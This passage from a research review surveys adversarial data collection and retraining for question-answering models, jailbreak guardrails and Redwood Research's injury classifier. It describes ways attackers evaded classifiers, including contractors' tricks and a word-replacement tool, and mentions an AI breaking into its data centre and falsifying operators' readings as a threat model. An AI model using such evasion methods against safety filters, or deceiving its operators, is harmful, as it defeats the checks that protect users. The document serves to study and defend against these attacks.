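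A standard result that Tian (2024), in *Lecture 2*, presents shows what the assumption leaves open. Suppose that a learning algorithm chooses a model $\hat h$ from a class $H$ using $n$ training examples. With high probability, its error rate on the new source is at most

$$\min_{h \in H} R_{\text{train}}(h) + 2C\sqrt{\frac{V}{n}} + \mathbb{E}\,\bigl|f_{\text{train}}(x) - f_{\text{test}}(x)\bigr| + d_{TV}(P_{\text{train}}, P_{\text{test}}) .$$

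The first term is the lowest error any model in the class could reach on the training source. The second term shrinks as $n$ grows; $V$ measures how flexible the class is, and $C$ is a constant. The third measures how often the right answers differ between the sources, and is zero under covariate shift. The last is the total variation distance, which is 0 when the two mixes of inputs are identical and 1 when they have nothing in common. More data from the same training source does not reduce it.

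For groups of inputs, this distance is half the sum of the absolute differences in their shares. Using only the first words "what", "who", "when" and everything else, the distance between the questions that fooled BERT and the standard questions is

$$\frac{1}{2} \cdot \frac{171 + 61 + 98 + 12}{1130} \approx 0.15 .$$

Finer groups could only increase this figure, so the bound allows at least 15 extra errors per 100 standard questions for a model trained on the fooled set. This is a worst case, and the actual loss could be much smaller or zero.

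Ben David, Lu and colleagues (2010), in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, proved that no algorithm with labelled examples from only one source can guarantee success on another unless the two mixes of inputs are similar and some single classifier in the algorithm's class does well on both. This is true even under covariate shift, where the mix of inputs changes but the correct label for each input does not.

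They also examined an obvious way to correct a skewed mix: giving more weight to the training examples that look most like the new inputs. They found pairs of problems that can't be told apart using the training data, where this reweighting greatly improves the result on one problem and badly damages it on the other.

Ben-David and Urner showed in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation* that, even under much stronger assumptions, the number of examples needed can grow without limit as the set of possible inputs grows, although most of them can be unlabelled examples from the new source. This may partly explain why 20 rounds produced a clear gain on ten passages but none on text from elsewhere.

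These theorems explain why a developer can't count on gains outside the training source. They don't explain why adversarial data should do worse than standard data, which have no such guarantee either. The difference has to come from how close each dataset is to the new inputs, how clean its labels are and how much a model can learn from it.

### Which explanations the experiments can separate

The matched sets of Kaushik and colleagues can separate the effect of writing questions against a model from the effect of keeping only the questions that fool it. Training on questions written against a model slightly lowered performance on ordinary questions, and keeping only those that fooled the model lowered it more. Performance also dropped for the model used to collect the questions, so the drop can't come only from the questions being specific to that model.

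The design can't separate skew, label errors and difficulty, because all three probably increase together from the standard set to the random set to the fooled set. Even the random set is likely to contain more errors than the standard one, since the bonus also rewards wrong answers. Separating these causes would take three more training runs on the same fooled questions: one with every label rechecked, one with the question types rebalanced to match the standard set, and one with both changes. If rechecking the labels recovered most of the loss, errors would be the main cause. If rebalancing the question types did, the main cause would be skew. Any loss left after both changes would point to difficulty, or to a skew that question types don't capture.

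## Which changes to collection and training keep the gains without the cost?

Adversarial data takes people longer to write and check, and models trained on it can do worse on ordinary inputs. The best-supported remedy is to have a model write many more questions in the style of the human-written ones. In question answering, this halved the rate at which new human attackers fooled the model and raised scores on nine of 12 out-of-domain datasets. Software that drafts questions for human writers cut writing time by more than a third, but models trained on those questions did slightly worse on out-of-domain tests unless the researchers mixed in standard data.

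Both remedies supplement two simpler ones from the earlier comparisons. Mixing in the original data limits the drop in performance on the original task, and retraining the model between rounds discourages writers from repeating the same trick.

### Synthetic questions modelled on human ones

Bartolo, Thrush and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Question Answering Model Robustness with Synthetic Adversarial Data Generation*, started from the questions that people had written to fool BiDAF, BERT and RoBERTa. They expanded this set in four steps:

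1. They chose source passages.
2. They picked out stretches of each passage that could serve as answers.
3. They trained a generator on human-written questions and had it write a question for each passage and answer.
4. They filtered the results. The best filter dropped low-confidence candidates, then had six question-answering models answer each remaining question and used their answers to correct the labels.

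They then trained RoBERTa on SQuAD, the human adversarial questions and the synthetic ones together.

The last step addresses the label errors that adversarial writing tends to produce, but if a question is so hard that all six models miss it, the filter can only discard it or give it a wrong label. The synthetic set can therefore contain many more examples of difficulties that people have already found, but few questions that the filtering models can't answer. *Models in the Loop* makes the related criticism that, without further human input, the variety of the questions is limited to what the generator can produce.

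In the most informative test, new crowdworkers tried to fool versions of RoBERTa trained with and without the synthetic questions. The table combines their success rates with scores that *Models in the Loop* reports for the same training mixtures. AddSent is an older test that adds a distracting sentence to each passage.

| RoBERTa's training data | SQuAD F1 | AddSent F1 | How often new writers fooled it |
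|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD + human adversarial questions | 92.5 | 83.4 | 17.6% |
| The same + synthetic questions | 94.8 | 86.0 | 8.8% |
| The same + synthetic questions, with extra outside passages | 94.9 | 87.1 | 12.3% |

The synthetic questions also removed the usual loss on ordinary questions. RoBERTa trained on SQuAD alone scored 93.5 on SQuAD. Adding the human adversarial questions lowered this to 92.5, and adding the synthetic ones raised it to 94.8. The new model also beat the best earlier result on the three adversarial tests from *Beat the AI* by 3.7 F1 points.

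The synthetic mixture with extra passages gave the best score on both fixed tests, but people fooled the model trained on it more often than the model trained on the other mixture (12.3% against 8.8%). Someone choosing between the two by AddSent would have picked the one that did worse against people. The gap may partly reflect which workers faced which model, but it is a reason not to treat a fixed adversarial test as a substitute for human attackers.

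The model got worse at some skills on CheckList, a suite of template-made tests that each target one skill. The human test also didn't include, for comparison, a model trained on equally many synthetic questions in an ordinary style, so part of the improvement may come from the larger training set.

The benefit of synthetic data also depends on the model. ELECTRA trained on SQuAD alone scored 85.0 on AddSent, already above RoBERTa trained with the human adversarial questions. Adding those questions raised ELECTRA to 86.1, and adding the synthetic ones left it at 85.7. *Models in the Loop* had people write adversarial questions against this fully trained ELECTRA, and checkers confirmed only 1.86% of them as breaks, compared with 8.8% for RoBERTa in an earlier study. The paper gives ELECTRA's greater robustness and stricter checking of the questions as the two likely causes of the lower rate.

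### Software that drafts questions for writers

In *Models in the Loop*, a writer highlights an answer in a passage, and a model called a generative annotation assistant drafts a question for it. The writer can accept the draft, edit it, ignore it or ask for another.

Two of the study's 20 conditions are the plain standard and adversarial baselines. The other 18 use an assistant and vary four things:

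- whether the writer is also trying to fool a model;
- whether the assistant learned from SQuAD, from the *Beat the AI* questions or from both;
- whether it first offers its likeliest drafts, those the question-answering model gets most wrong, or those the model is least sure about;
- whether it suggests the answer as well as the question.

The researchers trained a new ELECTRA model on 2,000 checked questions from each condition, as they did for the baselines. The table shows the adversarial baseline and four of the 15 conditions in which writers had help from an assistant and tried to fool a model. The last three columns give F1 scores.

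| Assistant | Median seconds per question | Fooling rate | Time per break | Questions that beat BERT | Questions that beat RoBERTa | Average of 12 datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.5 | 1.86% | 81 min | 34.2 | 26.9 | 58.8 |
| Trained on SQuAD, least certain drafts first | 62.1 | 2.41% | 55 min | 31.1 | 24.4 | 58.4 |
| Trained on adversarial questions, likeliest drafts first | 54.2 | 3.09% | 41 min | 36.9 | 29.8 | 56.8 |
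| The same, also suggesting answers | 38.5 | 5.63% | 16 min | 40.3 | 30.7 | 55.9 |
| Trained on adversarial questions, most often wrong drafts first, also suggesting answers | 44.2 | 9.46% | 11 min | 36.2 | 30.3 | 55.2 |

The fastest condition cut writing time by 37%. It raised F1 by 6.1 points on the questions that beat BERT and by 3.8 on those that beat RoBERTa, but lost 2.9 points on the 12 datasets. More than a quarter of that loss comes from SearchQA, whose scores are unstable.

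Training on questions from any of the 15 assisted conditions gave lower accuracy than training on the unassisted writers' questions, both on the 12 datasets and on the questions BiDAF got wrong. This evidence is limited because each condition has only one training set, and if all 16 conditions were equally good, the unassisted one would still come first one time in 16. But the assistants clearly didn't improve out-of-domain accuracy.

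The gains on adversarial tests depended on the assistant's training data. On the questions that beat RoBERTa, assistants trained on SQuAD gave worse results than no assistant (24.1 to 24.4, against 26.9), while those trained only on adversarial questions gave better results in all six conditions. Those adversarial questions came from the same collection as the tests, so some of the collection's style may have carried over along with its difficulty. Training these assistants also requires a large set of human-written adversarial questions before they can save any time.

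Three further conditions gave writers an assistant but no model to fool. In one, the assistant showed writers the drafts that the question-answering model got wrong first, and 4.02% of the finished questions were confirmed breaks, more than twice the rate of the unassisted writers who were trying to fool the model. But ELECTRA trained on these questions averaged only 54.3 on the 12 datasets and scored 20.0 on the questions that beat RoBERTa, so the higher fooling rate did not mean better training data.

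Adding 2,000 SQuAD questions to every training set barely changed most differences between the conditions, but it helped the fastest one. Its deficit on the 12 datasets shrank from 2.9 points to 0.4 (59.7 against 60.1), and its lead on the questions BERT got wrong grew to 9.3 points. Two of the 15 assisted conditions now beat the baseline on the 12 datasets, the better one by 0.9 points. A difference of this size could be noise, but the results suggest that a developer who keeps some standard data can use the faster method with little or no loss elsewhere.

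The saving in total cost is smaller than 37%, because three people still checked every question. Writers asked for fewer than one draft per question on average, so they wrote some questions without help. No new attackers tried to fool the models trained on the assisted data.

### Expanding a few attacks into a training set

Since 2024, researchers have used the same idea to protect language models from jailbreaks, inputs that get a model to give help it was trained to refuse. They usually leave the language model unchanged and retrain a guardrail, a separate classifier that screens the model's inputs or outputs.

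Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024), in *Rapid Response*, gave their guardrail as few as one successful example of each of six known attack strategies. A language model wrote 1,000 variants per strategy, and the researchers trained the guardrail on these and on harmless user queries. Attack success fell by 99.6% on new attacks using the same strategies and by 93.6% on altered versions that the guardrail had never seen. Generating more variants per attack helped a great deal, while using a stronger generator had mixed effects.

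Peng and colleagues set the guardrail's threshold to keep its refusal rate unchanged, and refusals of harmless queries rose only slightly. However, the harmless queries for training and testing both came from WildChat, so these refusals could rise more on other traffic. The attacks were also automated, and nobody adapted them to the retrained guardrail.

*Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) starts from a written list of rules instead of observed attacks. A model generates queries covering the rules' categories, along with harmful and harmless answers to them, and automatic augmentation then makes the data more varied.

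A guardrail from the security company Sangfor, described in *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026), is the clearest example of a working product that expands observed attacks into more training data. Company staff confirm a new threat and supply at least 30 examples, which language models turn into about 4,000 training samples, half harmful and half harmless. If the threat is a new disguise, the system rewrites both harmful and harmless requests in that disguise, so the guardrail can't learn that the disguise itself means harm. If the threat is a new harmful topic, every harmless sample is a request on the same topic that comes close to being harmful.

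After six rounds, average F1 on the six new threats had risen from 58.3 to 97.9. Scores rose by up to 3 points on five of six general benchmarks and fell by 0.2 on the other. The process took 16 to 24 hours per threat, including about two hours of human work, compared with 40 to 90 hours for the older manual process. A large gain was likely because the researchers, some of whom work for Sangfor, chose threats that the first version had missed.

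Training on one threat helped little with the next. For the five threats after the first, F1 rose by an average of 6.7 points before the guardrail trained on them and by another 36.3 points once it did. Over two months, the system handled 14 of 15 threats without passing them to staff. It failed on attacks in a language that the generators handled poorly, as one would expect with model-written data.

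Ming and colleagues also unintentionally repeated the comparison between questions that fool a model and questions that were only meant to. They called a sample hard if the old guardrail misjudged it at least once in eight attempts or had low average confidence in its answers. The table gives F1 for two of the threats.

| Training samples for the new threat | Gambling: samples | Gambling: F1 | Role-play: samples | Role-play: F1 |
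|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 4,000 | 97.3 | 4,000 | 98.5 |
| Hard only | 2,080 | 90.1 | 1,674 | 89.4 |
| Hard, plus some easy ones | 2,740 | 98.6 | 2,235 | 98.4 |

Leaving out every easy sample lowered scores by 7 to 9 points compared with the full set, and adding back about 600 easy samples recovered the loss. On gambling requests, the guardrail trained only on hard samples also wrongly flagged 8.8% of harmless messages, compared with 1.5% for the one trained on the mixture. Kaushik and colleagues similarly found that a random sample of adversarial writers' questions makes better training data than only the questions that fooled the model.

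Training can also use attacks written by a model instead of by people. In *IH-Challenge*, Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026) trained OpenAI's GPT-5-Mini to follow higher-priority instructions, such as the operator's, when a user or an outside tool contradicts them. An attacking model wrote each attack, tried it on the current version of GPT-5-Mini and revised it using the result. A short program checked whether the attack had succeeded. People who adapted their attacks to the model succeeded 36.2% of the time before training and about 12% after it.

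The training data included tasks on which refusing counted as failure and a small set of general tasks to protect the model's other abilities. Scores on science and mathematics questions barely changed, but the model's win rate in ordinary chat against an older OpenAI model fell from 71% to 66%, and its user preference score fell from 0.46 to 0.40.

### The remedies on one footing

| Remedy | Adversarial tests | Ordinary and out-of-domain tests | Fresh human attackers |
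|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic questions added to human ones | +3.7 F1 | Better on 9 of 12 datasets | Fooling rate 17.6% → 8.8% |
| Fastest drafting assistant, against unassisted adversarial writing | +6.1 and +3.8 F1 on the two hardest tests, −3.3 on the easiest | −2.9 F1 on 12 datasets | Not used |
| The same, both sides with 2,000 SQuAD questions | +9.3 and +4.6 F1 on the two hardest tests, +0.7 on the easiest | −0.4 F1 on 12 datasets | Not used |
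| Guardrail trained on variants of observed attacks (*Rapid Response*) | Attack success down 99.6%, or 93.6% on altered attacks | Slightly more refusals | Not used |
| Guardrail retrained for each new threat (Sangfor) | F1 58.3 → 97.9 | Better on 5 of 6 benchmarks | Not used |
| Training against a model that writes attacks (*IH-Challenge*) | Better on most tests | Little change on science and mathematics, worse in chat | Attack success 36.2% → about 12% |

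Only the synthetic questions improved all three kinds of result, and only two of the remedies were tested against new human attackers. In both tests, the improved model had trained on more data than its baseline, and neither test included a model trained on the same amount of extra standard data. For question answering, the drafting experiment suggests that such a model would have gained less, because every training set written without a model to fool led to worse results on the 12 datasets than every set written to fool one.

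## Can retraining on human-found breaks remove the worst failures?

Retraining did not remove the worst failures in the project that aimed most directly at near-zero failure. Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, trained a classifier on thousands of adversarial examples so that it would almost never miss an injury in a story. Attackers then needed twice as long to find each break. But in about 40 minutes, one of the researchers still got the classifier to pass a sentence that plainly describes a death.

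Ziegler and colleagues wanted methods for settings where a single failure could be catastrophic, so lowering the average error rate was not enough. Surge AI, a data-labelling company that supplied contractors for the project, described the target as 99.999% reliability.

### A filter for stories

A language model with 2.7 billion parameters, fine-tuned on fan fiction, takes three sentences of a story and generates the next one. The new sentence must not introduce an injury to a person or animal, or reveal that an earlier injury was worse than the reader would expect. Anything at least as bad as a bruise or a cut counts as an injury, including illness and death. Non-expert labellers can apply this rule, but no simple program can check it.

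The classifier is a 304-million-parameter version of DeBERTa. It scores each proposed sentence for the probability of an injury. If the score is above a threshold, the system discards the sentence and tries again, up to 100 times. A catastrophic failure is an injurious sentence that the classifier passes.

The researchers had contractors compare filtered sentences with unfiltered ones, and chose the strictest thresholds, between 0.17% and 0.21%, that left the stories about as good as before. At these thresholds, the filter blocks a sentence if the classifier gives it about a 1 in 500 chance or more of being injurious. It rejects about a quarter of harmless snippets (a snippet is the three sentences plus the new one), but contractors preferred the final version's filtered sentences 49.4% of the time, where 50% would mean no loss of quality. Such a strict threshold may not work on other tasks.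 Ziegler told Filan, in *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler*, that a story can continue in many acceptable ways, and that he would expect quality to drop more on tasks with fewer good answers.

### Three rounds of attacks

The team trained the baseline classifier on 166,210 labelled snippets. To include more injuries, they searched for words that suggest them, such as "sliced" near "sword" but not near "bread". They then attacked the classifier in three rounds, using a different method in each.

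In the first round, contractors wrote snippets by hand while watching the classifier's score. They could submit a snippet if it scored below 5% and they believed it described an injury. In the second, the language model GPT-3 paraphrased existing examples, and the team kept the paraphrases that the classifier passed. In the third, contractors rewrote injurious snippets with a tool that highlighted the most influential words. Clicking a word brought up plausible replacements, ordered by how far each would lower the score. In one example, the score fell from 67% to 0.2% in 23 minutes.

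| Training data | Snippets | Labelled injurious |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary story snippets | 166,210 | 10% |
| Written by hand | 1,492 | 46% |
| Paraphrased by GPT-3 | 12,514 | 21% |
| Rewritten with the tool | 4,904 | 62% |

Labellers marked fewer than half of the handwritten snippets as injurious, although the writers believed all of them were. Most of the paraphrases were also harmless, so the classifier had correctly passed those.

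For each new version of the classifier, the team added examples of one more kind of attack to the previous version's training data and removed the same number of ordinary snippets, so every version trained on 166,210 snippets. In the final version, 18,910 of these (11%) came from the attacks. Many earlier studies did not keep the amount of training data constant.

### Attackers needed twice as long

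Contractors then attacked all four versions with the tool for 14 days, under the blinded daily rotation described earlier. They started from new injurious snippets and had to get the score below the strict threshold instead of the 5% used during training. Two other contractors labelled each result, and a third settled disagreements. A smaller experiment measured how long the same job took without the tool. The table gives the average minutes per break, with 95% confidence intervals.

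| | Baseline classifier | Final classifier |
|---|---|---|
| With the tool | 13 (12–14) | 26 (24–29) |
| Without the tool | 20 (16–24) | 44 (31–67) |

Retraining helped against this kind of attack. Without the tool, time per break rose 2.2-fold, with an interval from 1.5 to 3.5. With the tool, it rose at each step, even for the versions trained only on handwritten or paraphrased attacks, so some of the protection carried over to a method that wasn't in their training. The intervals don't cover variation between training runs, because each version is a single model, chosen from 25 runs for its low miss rate on validation data.

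The gain is also small compared with the project's aim, since a contractor with the tool would still find about 18 breaks in the final classifier in an eight-hour day. The tool offset most of the gain from three rounds of retraining. An attacker with it needed 26 minutes to break the final classifier, not much more than the 20 minutes an attacker without it needed to break the baseline.

### Ordinary failures stayed where they were

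The team also tested each version on the 100,033 ordinary snippets. They estimated how often an injury would get through when the classifier filters the generator's output. This differs from the plain miss rate because the classifier has more chances to make a mistake on prompts that tend to lead to injuries.

| Version | Injuries missed (of 2,447) | Harmless snippets blocked | Injuries per 100,000 filtered sentences (95% interval) |
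|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 2 | 25.5% | 3.0 (0–7.0) |
| + handwritten | 3 | 27.0% | 4.9 (0–10.0) |
| + paraphrased | 2 | 27.8% | 3.4 (0–8.0) |
| + rewritten with the tool | 2 | 24.5% | 2.2 (0–5.6) |

About 2.4% of unfiltered snippets were injurious, and the baseline cut that rate roughly 800-fold before any training on adversarial examples. Nearly all of this reduction came from the strict threshold.

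The test is too small to show whether retraining helped or hurt on ordinary text. By a rough calculation, researchers would need about 23 times as many snippets, or more than two million, to have an 80% chance of detecting a halved miss rate, assuming the versions' misses were independent. Even at looser thresholds, where every version makes more mistakes, the researchers saw no clear difference. They had replaced 11% of the ordinary training data with quite different data, so seeing no clear harm is a mildly good result.

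The results on harmless snippets are more reliable because there are so many of them. The final version blocked slightly fewer of them than the baseline did, so flagging more ordinary text is not what made it harder to fool. By contrast, the retrained classifier in the study by Dinan and colleagues did flag more harmless comments.

The four versions missed only four different snippets in total, all printed in the paper. Every version missed a line that hints at someone's death in a past life. The baseline also missed a sigh of "Not like Alex" in a passage about dying, the only one of the four snippets that the researchers called clearly injurious. The final version caught that snippet but missed a new, less clearly injurious one, in which a woman tells a man that he didn't look so good when she last saw him. On ordinary text, retraining replaced one failure with another, but this could easily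 be chance.

### Most of the remaining breaks were old ones

The team's cross-version table has far more examples. Later classifiers missed steadily fewer injuries on the breaks that contractors had found against other versions, and the final classifier resisted the attacks written against earlier versions.

The attacks on the final classifier worked nearly as well on the earlier ones, so Ziegler and colleagues conclude that the final classifier's failures were largely there from the start. This is more convincing because the tool ranked replacement words only by their effect on the final classifier, and snippets tuned to one model would be expected to work less well on another.

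However, the contractors edited injurious snippets, so the table can't show new weaknesses on text very different from those snippets. The next section covers other studies of whether repairs create new failures.

The remaining breaks also seemed less severe. One researcher rated ten snippets per version on a scale from 1 (no injury) to 10 (a specific injury of maximum severity), without knowing which version each one had fooled. The average rating was lower for the later versions. The worst of the ten that fooled the baseline mentions a character's only remaining hand. The worst that fooled the final version has a woman meet her father in the afterlife, which implies that he had died. This is weak evidence because it rests on one rater and forty snippets, and the contractors may not have submitted the worst breaks they could have found.

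### A death that the classifier passed

In a retrospective posted under his username, first author Ziegler reports two follow-up results that make the paper's gains look smaller (dmz (2022), in *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project [Redwood Research]*).

The first failure, the severe one, came from Nate Thomas, another of the paper's coauthors, who used the rewriting tool to build a quiet scene between lovers in a garden. In the final sentence, the man's eyes explode and he dies instantly, followed by a list of patrol boats and secret movements. The classifier gave this a 0.10% chance of being injurious, below its threshold of 0.18%. The paper's appendix contains an almost identical scene, found after about an hour, in which the man's heart explodes. The two share so much wording that they probably count as one discovery.

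This example shows that severe failures survived the retraining. It doesn't show whether they became rarer, because nobody reported how long a researcher needs to find an equally severe failure in the baseline. We also can't compare the 40 minutes with the contractors' 26 minutes, because the contractors weren't looking for severe failures and the researchers used different tricks.

The second result concerns what the classifier had learned. With a cut-off of 50%, the usual point for deciding between two answers, it called more than 99% of the tool-assisted rewrites in the validation set harmless. Labellers had marked 79% of the rewrites in the training set as injurious. (The paper gives 62%. The higher figure may include snippets marked "Unsure", which the team treated as injurious in training.)

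The paper also reports that each classifier missed very few injuries in validation data of the kinds it had trained on. This is consistent with the previous result because the two use different thresholds. A rewrite that scores 5% counts as harmless in the previous result but is blocked by the strict threshold used in validation. The classifier had not learned that these snippets describe injuries, but it scored them somewhat above the strict threshold, which was enough to block them. Blocking some of the rewrites required no new learning, since contractors could submit anything that scored below 5% during training, and the strict threshold would have blocked a snippet that scored 1%.

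### Did the classifier learn the attackers' style?

dmz suspects that much of the apparent gain came from recognising the attacks by their style. Text that contractors have rewritten word by word to lower a score tends to read oddly. A classifier could learn to be wary of that oddness without getting any better at noticing injuries. It would then resist the same attackers, while a severe injury in ordinary-looking prose, or in a different kind of odd prose, would still get through.

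The strict threshold makes this shortcut very effective. Suppose a classifier handled ordinary snippets as before but scored every rewrite by its style alone. Since 62% of the training rewrites were injurious, it would score each rewrite at about 62%, more than 300 times the threshold, and block them all, including the harmless ones. The real classifier scored nearly all the rewrites below 50%, so it did not go that far, but a much smaller shift would have the same effect.

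Two of the paper's results count against the idea that the classifier learned only the marks that the tool leaves on a text. Attackers who worked without the tool took more than twice as long to break the classifier as before, and training on handwritten and paraphrased attacks also slowed down attackers who used the tool. The classifier could still have learned habits that the contractors shared whichever way they worked, such as the kinds of hint they preferred.

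Comparing how often the final classifier blocks harmless and injurious rewrites could separate the two explanations. Labellers judged 16% of the 1,584 test rewrites to be harmless. If the classifier blocks the harmless rewrites that got past earlier versions about as often as the injurious ones, it is reacting to style, but if it blocks the injurious ones much more often, it has learned something about injuries. The team published the snippets and the classifiers, but neither the paper nor the retrospective reports this comparison.

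According to dmz, more rounds would have weakened the shortcut. Once a classifier blocks everything that looks like an attack, only attacks that look like ordinary text still work, and training on these would have to teach it about injuries.

### Why the project fell short

The retrospective offers several reasons for the shortfall. It labels them as informed speculation, and the project's data support them to different degrees.

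The examples were too mild. The team had told contractors to push the classifier's score as low as possible while keeping the snippet injurious, so they wrote close to the borderline. In a typical break against the final classifier, a woman who has just slit a throat tells her companion that he made it look so easy the day before that she thought she would try it. The reader has to infer the earlier victim. The labelling results support this, since two labellers disagreed on 10.2% of the adversarial snippets and only 0.39% of the ordinary ones. The test labels also left out the "Unsure" option by mistake, so labellers had to call borderline cases either injurious or harmless.

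A lack of severe injuries can't be the whole explanation, though. After the replacements, the final classifier's training data still contained roughly 14,700 injurious snippets from ordinary stories, many of which presumably described plain wounds and deaths. The data lacked severe injuries written to get past the classifier. Paying contractors for severity, as the retrospective proposes, would have supplied these, but the team did not try it.

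**The classifier changed too rarely.** During the final attack, the team retrained the classifier only once, partway through. Surge AI describes two of the tricks its contractors relied on. One was to write that something must happen to prevent an injury, then that it did not happen. For example, a character has to press a button before a crate crushes her legs, and the time runs out. The other was to describe blood or wounds in poetic language. Easier tricks, such as euphemisms and double negatives, had failed from the start. Ziegler told Filan that the contractors used only a handful of strategies and that others almost certainly existed.

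There is good evidence that the attacks were repetitive. More frequent retraining might have fixed this, but the project did not test that, because every version came from the same retraining schedule. The best evidence that it would help comes from the 20-round experiment by Wallace and colleagues, in which writers who faced a changing model repeated themselves less.

According to the retrospective, the model fit the adversarial examples poorly because it was small and there were only about 6,000 of them. Repeating these examples three to five times more often in training made almost no difference, so the ordinary data probably had not outweighed them, though the researchers collected no rigorous data on this.

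The effect of the classifier's size is hard to separate from the effect of how the team trained it. They trained it for only one pass over the data, which may be too little for a model of any size to learn unusual examples. They also chose among the training runs by miss rate at a strict threshold, which did not favour models that scored injurious rewrites above 50%.

In a comment on dmz's post, Quintin Pope reported that GPT-3, a far larger model than the classifier, also found no violence in the scene of the death in the garden when he asked it directly. It answered correctly when he used a slightly adjusted prompt that had it work through the text step by step. Thomas replied that another model's success on this snippet means little, since he had built the snippet to fool the classifier. The useful measure would be how long it takes to find a failure in the larger model with the same tools.

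The retrospective also argues that the team would have learned little about the problem they cared about by using a bigger model. A classifier can miss an injury just because it doesn't understand the scene. The catastrophes that worry Redwood would come from systems capable enough to cause them on purpose, for example by breaking into their own data centre and sending false readings to the operators. To study something closer to this, the team would have counted only vividly described injuries and trained the generator itself to avoid them. A weak model would then rarely fail, because describing an injury vividly takes some skill. Ziegler also told Filan he wished the team had tested against a narrow definition of injury and trained on a wider one, which would have left a margin of safety between them.

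### The team's own verdict and what followed

The first post about the results, in May 2022, presented them as progress. In September, the team wrote that the post's tone had been too positive, that they regretted giving a misleading impression of how much they had achieved, and that they had added a note to say so. Ziegler told Filan that the results were "a little bit disappointing" compared with the team's original hopes. In the retrospective, the team concluded that robustness in a hard setting will not come easily to a team that makes many mistakes. They did not treat the results as proof that adversarial training fails, because poor choices in the training process could explain them.

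When a reader asked why the project had ended if the team knew what to fix, dmz answered that most of the changes would have meant starting again, and that the team could learn faster in simpler settings. The team moved to tasks where a program can check for failure, so they didn't have to wait for human labels. They planned to use these tasks to test whether training on weak attacks protects against strong ones, and how often a model needs updating. Another reader later asked whether the team would repeat the work with newer, larger models, and got no reply.

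Redwood then moved on to other research. In *The inaugural Redwood Research podcast*, Shlegeris and Greenblatt recall a benchmark for detecting when an AI system has tampered with measurements, followed by work on "AI control", which tries to prevent a model from doing serious damage even if it is working against the people who run it.

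## Do failures move elsewhere when the found ones are repaired?

Retraining sometimes creates new failures, but more often it fixes the known ones and leaves other old ones in place. In the injury study, for instance, most of the attacks that worked on the final classifier also worked on the earlier versions. The clearest cases of a repair creating new failures come from image models, where the attacks were not written by hand.

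People use "the failures moved" for four different things, and each needs its own test.

| What happened | Test that would show it |
|---|---|
| Attackers found old failures that had been there all along | Run the old model on the breaks found against the new one. It fails on them too. |
| Retraining caused new failures | Run the same test. The old model gets many of the new breaks right, more than a second copy of the new model does. |
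| Over-correction: the model now handles harmless inputs wrongly | Compare the old and new models on harmless inputs, including ones that resemble attacks. |
| Good behaviour depends on signs of an attack | Give the new model the same harmful content with and without the marks of known attacks. |

The remedy depends on the kind of failure. If the remaining failures existed before the adversarial training, the defender needs to search longer for them. If the training introduced them, changing how the model trains may help. If the model over-corrects, its training data needs harmless examples. If it behaves well only when it sees signs of an attack, the defender needs attacks that look like ordinary inputs.

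### A slightly changed attack

A retrained model can still fail on nearly the same attack. In *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, Jia and Liang (2017) attacked question-answering models by adding a distracting sentence to the passage. A program generated the sentence from the question by swapping some words for similar or opposite ones and making up an answer. For example, it turned "What ABC division handles domestic television distribution?" into "The NBC division of Central Park handles foreign television distribution." Crowdworkers then corrected the grammar and removed any sentence that contradicted the right answer. The attack lowered average F1 across 16 published models from 75.4 to 36.4.

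Jia and Liang then trained BiDAF on SQuAD plus a distracting sentence for every training example. They generated these sentences without crowdworkers because the full procedure would have cost too much. To see what the model had learned, they tested it on a slightly changed attack, which used different made-up answers (for a person, "Charles Babbage" instead of "Jeff Dean") and put the distracting sentence at the start of the passage instead of the end. The table gives F1.

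| Test | Trained on SQuAD | Trained on SQuAD and distracting sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary questions | 75.8 | 75.1 |
| Original attack | 34.8 | 70.4 |
| Changed attack | 34.3 | 39.2 |

Retraining raised the model's score by 35.6 points on the attack used in the training data and by 4.9 points on a changed version of that attack. Jia and Liang suggest that the model had learned to ignore the last sentence and to reject the usual made-up answers. It can't have ignored the last sentence every time, because some ordinary questions have their answers there and its score on ordinary questions barely fell.

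These failures existed before the training, since the model trained without distracting sentences did just as badly on the changed attack. The test probably exaggerates the problem for human-written data, because a program puts every distracting sentence in the same place and people vary more. *Robust Machine Comprehension Models via Adversarial Training* (2018) reports that training on more varied distracting sentences made an existing model significantly more robust.

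Another of Jia and Liang's experiments shows how running old models on new attacks can give a misleading result. They used a search program to find ten-word strings, mostly gibberish, that misled a particular model. On the strings found for BiDAF, BiDAF scored 4.8 and an ensemble of BiDAF models scored 46.4, though neither had trained on any attacks. If the ensemble had been the "old version" in a cross-version table, BiDAF's failures would have looked new, although they came only from fitting the strings to one model. With readable sentences chosen to mislead BiDAF, the two scores were close (34.3 and 37.4). The cross-version test is therefore more reliable for attacks in plain language than for attacks tuned word by word.

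### What a small dose of hard examples reveals

Liu, Schwartz and Smith (2019), in *Inoculation by Fine-Tuning*, propose a way to find out why a model fails on a set of hard examples. They continue training the model on a small number of those examples, then score it on the rest of the hard set and on the original test. There are three clear outcomes:

- The model does well on both tests. The original training data probably lacked examples of this kind.
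- Neither score changes. The model itself can't handle the problem, at least not after so little training.
- The original score falls. Something in the hard set conflicts with the original data.

The experiments tested models older than BERT on five NLI sets that a program had made from ordinary examples, and on Jia and Liang's distracting sentences.

| Hard set | How it differs from ordinary examples | Result |
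|---|---|---|
| Word overlap | "and true is true" added to the hypothesis | Gap nearly closed, original score kept |
| Negation | "and false is not true" added to the hypothesis | Gap nearly closed, original score kept |
| Spelling errors | A misspelled word | Little change in either score |
| Length mismatch | "and true is true" added five times to the premise | Little change in either score |
| Numerical reasoning | Simple sums and comparisons | Gap closed, original score fell substantially |
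| Distracting sentences | One added to each passage | About 60% of the gap closed, original score fell |

Failures on word overlap and negation look alarming on a test but take very little extra training to repair. One of the models closed over 90% of the gap after training on 100 examples, less than 0.03% of its original training set.

The numerical result is more worrying, because one model closed that gap too after only 100 examples, which is too few to teach arithmetic. Liu and colleagues found that a program with three simple rules scores above 80% on the numerical examples. The rules exploit patterns in the wording. About 35% of the hypotheses contain "more than" or "less than", and 95% of those are labelled "neutral". A model that learns to answer "neutral" whenever it sees "more than" will get some ordinary hypotheses wrong that it used to get right. This probably explains part of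 the fall on the original test, and it would be a new failure caused by the repair.

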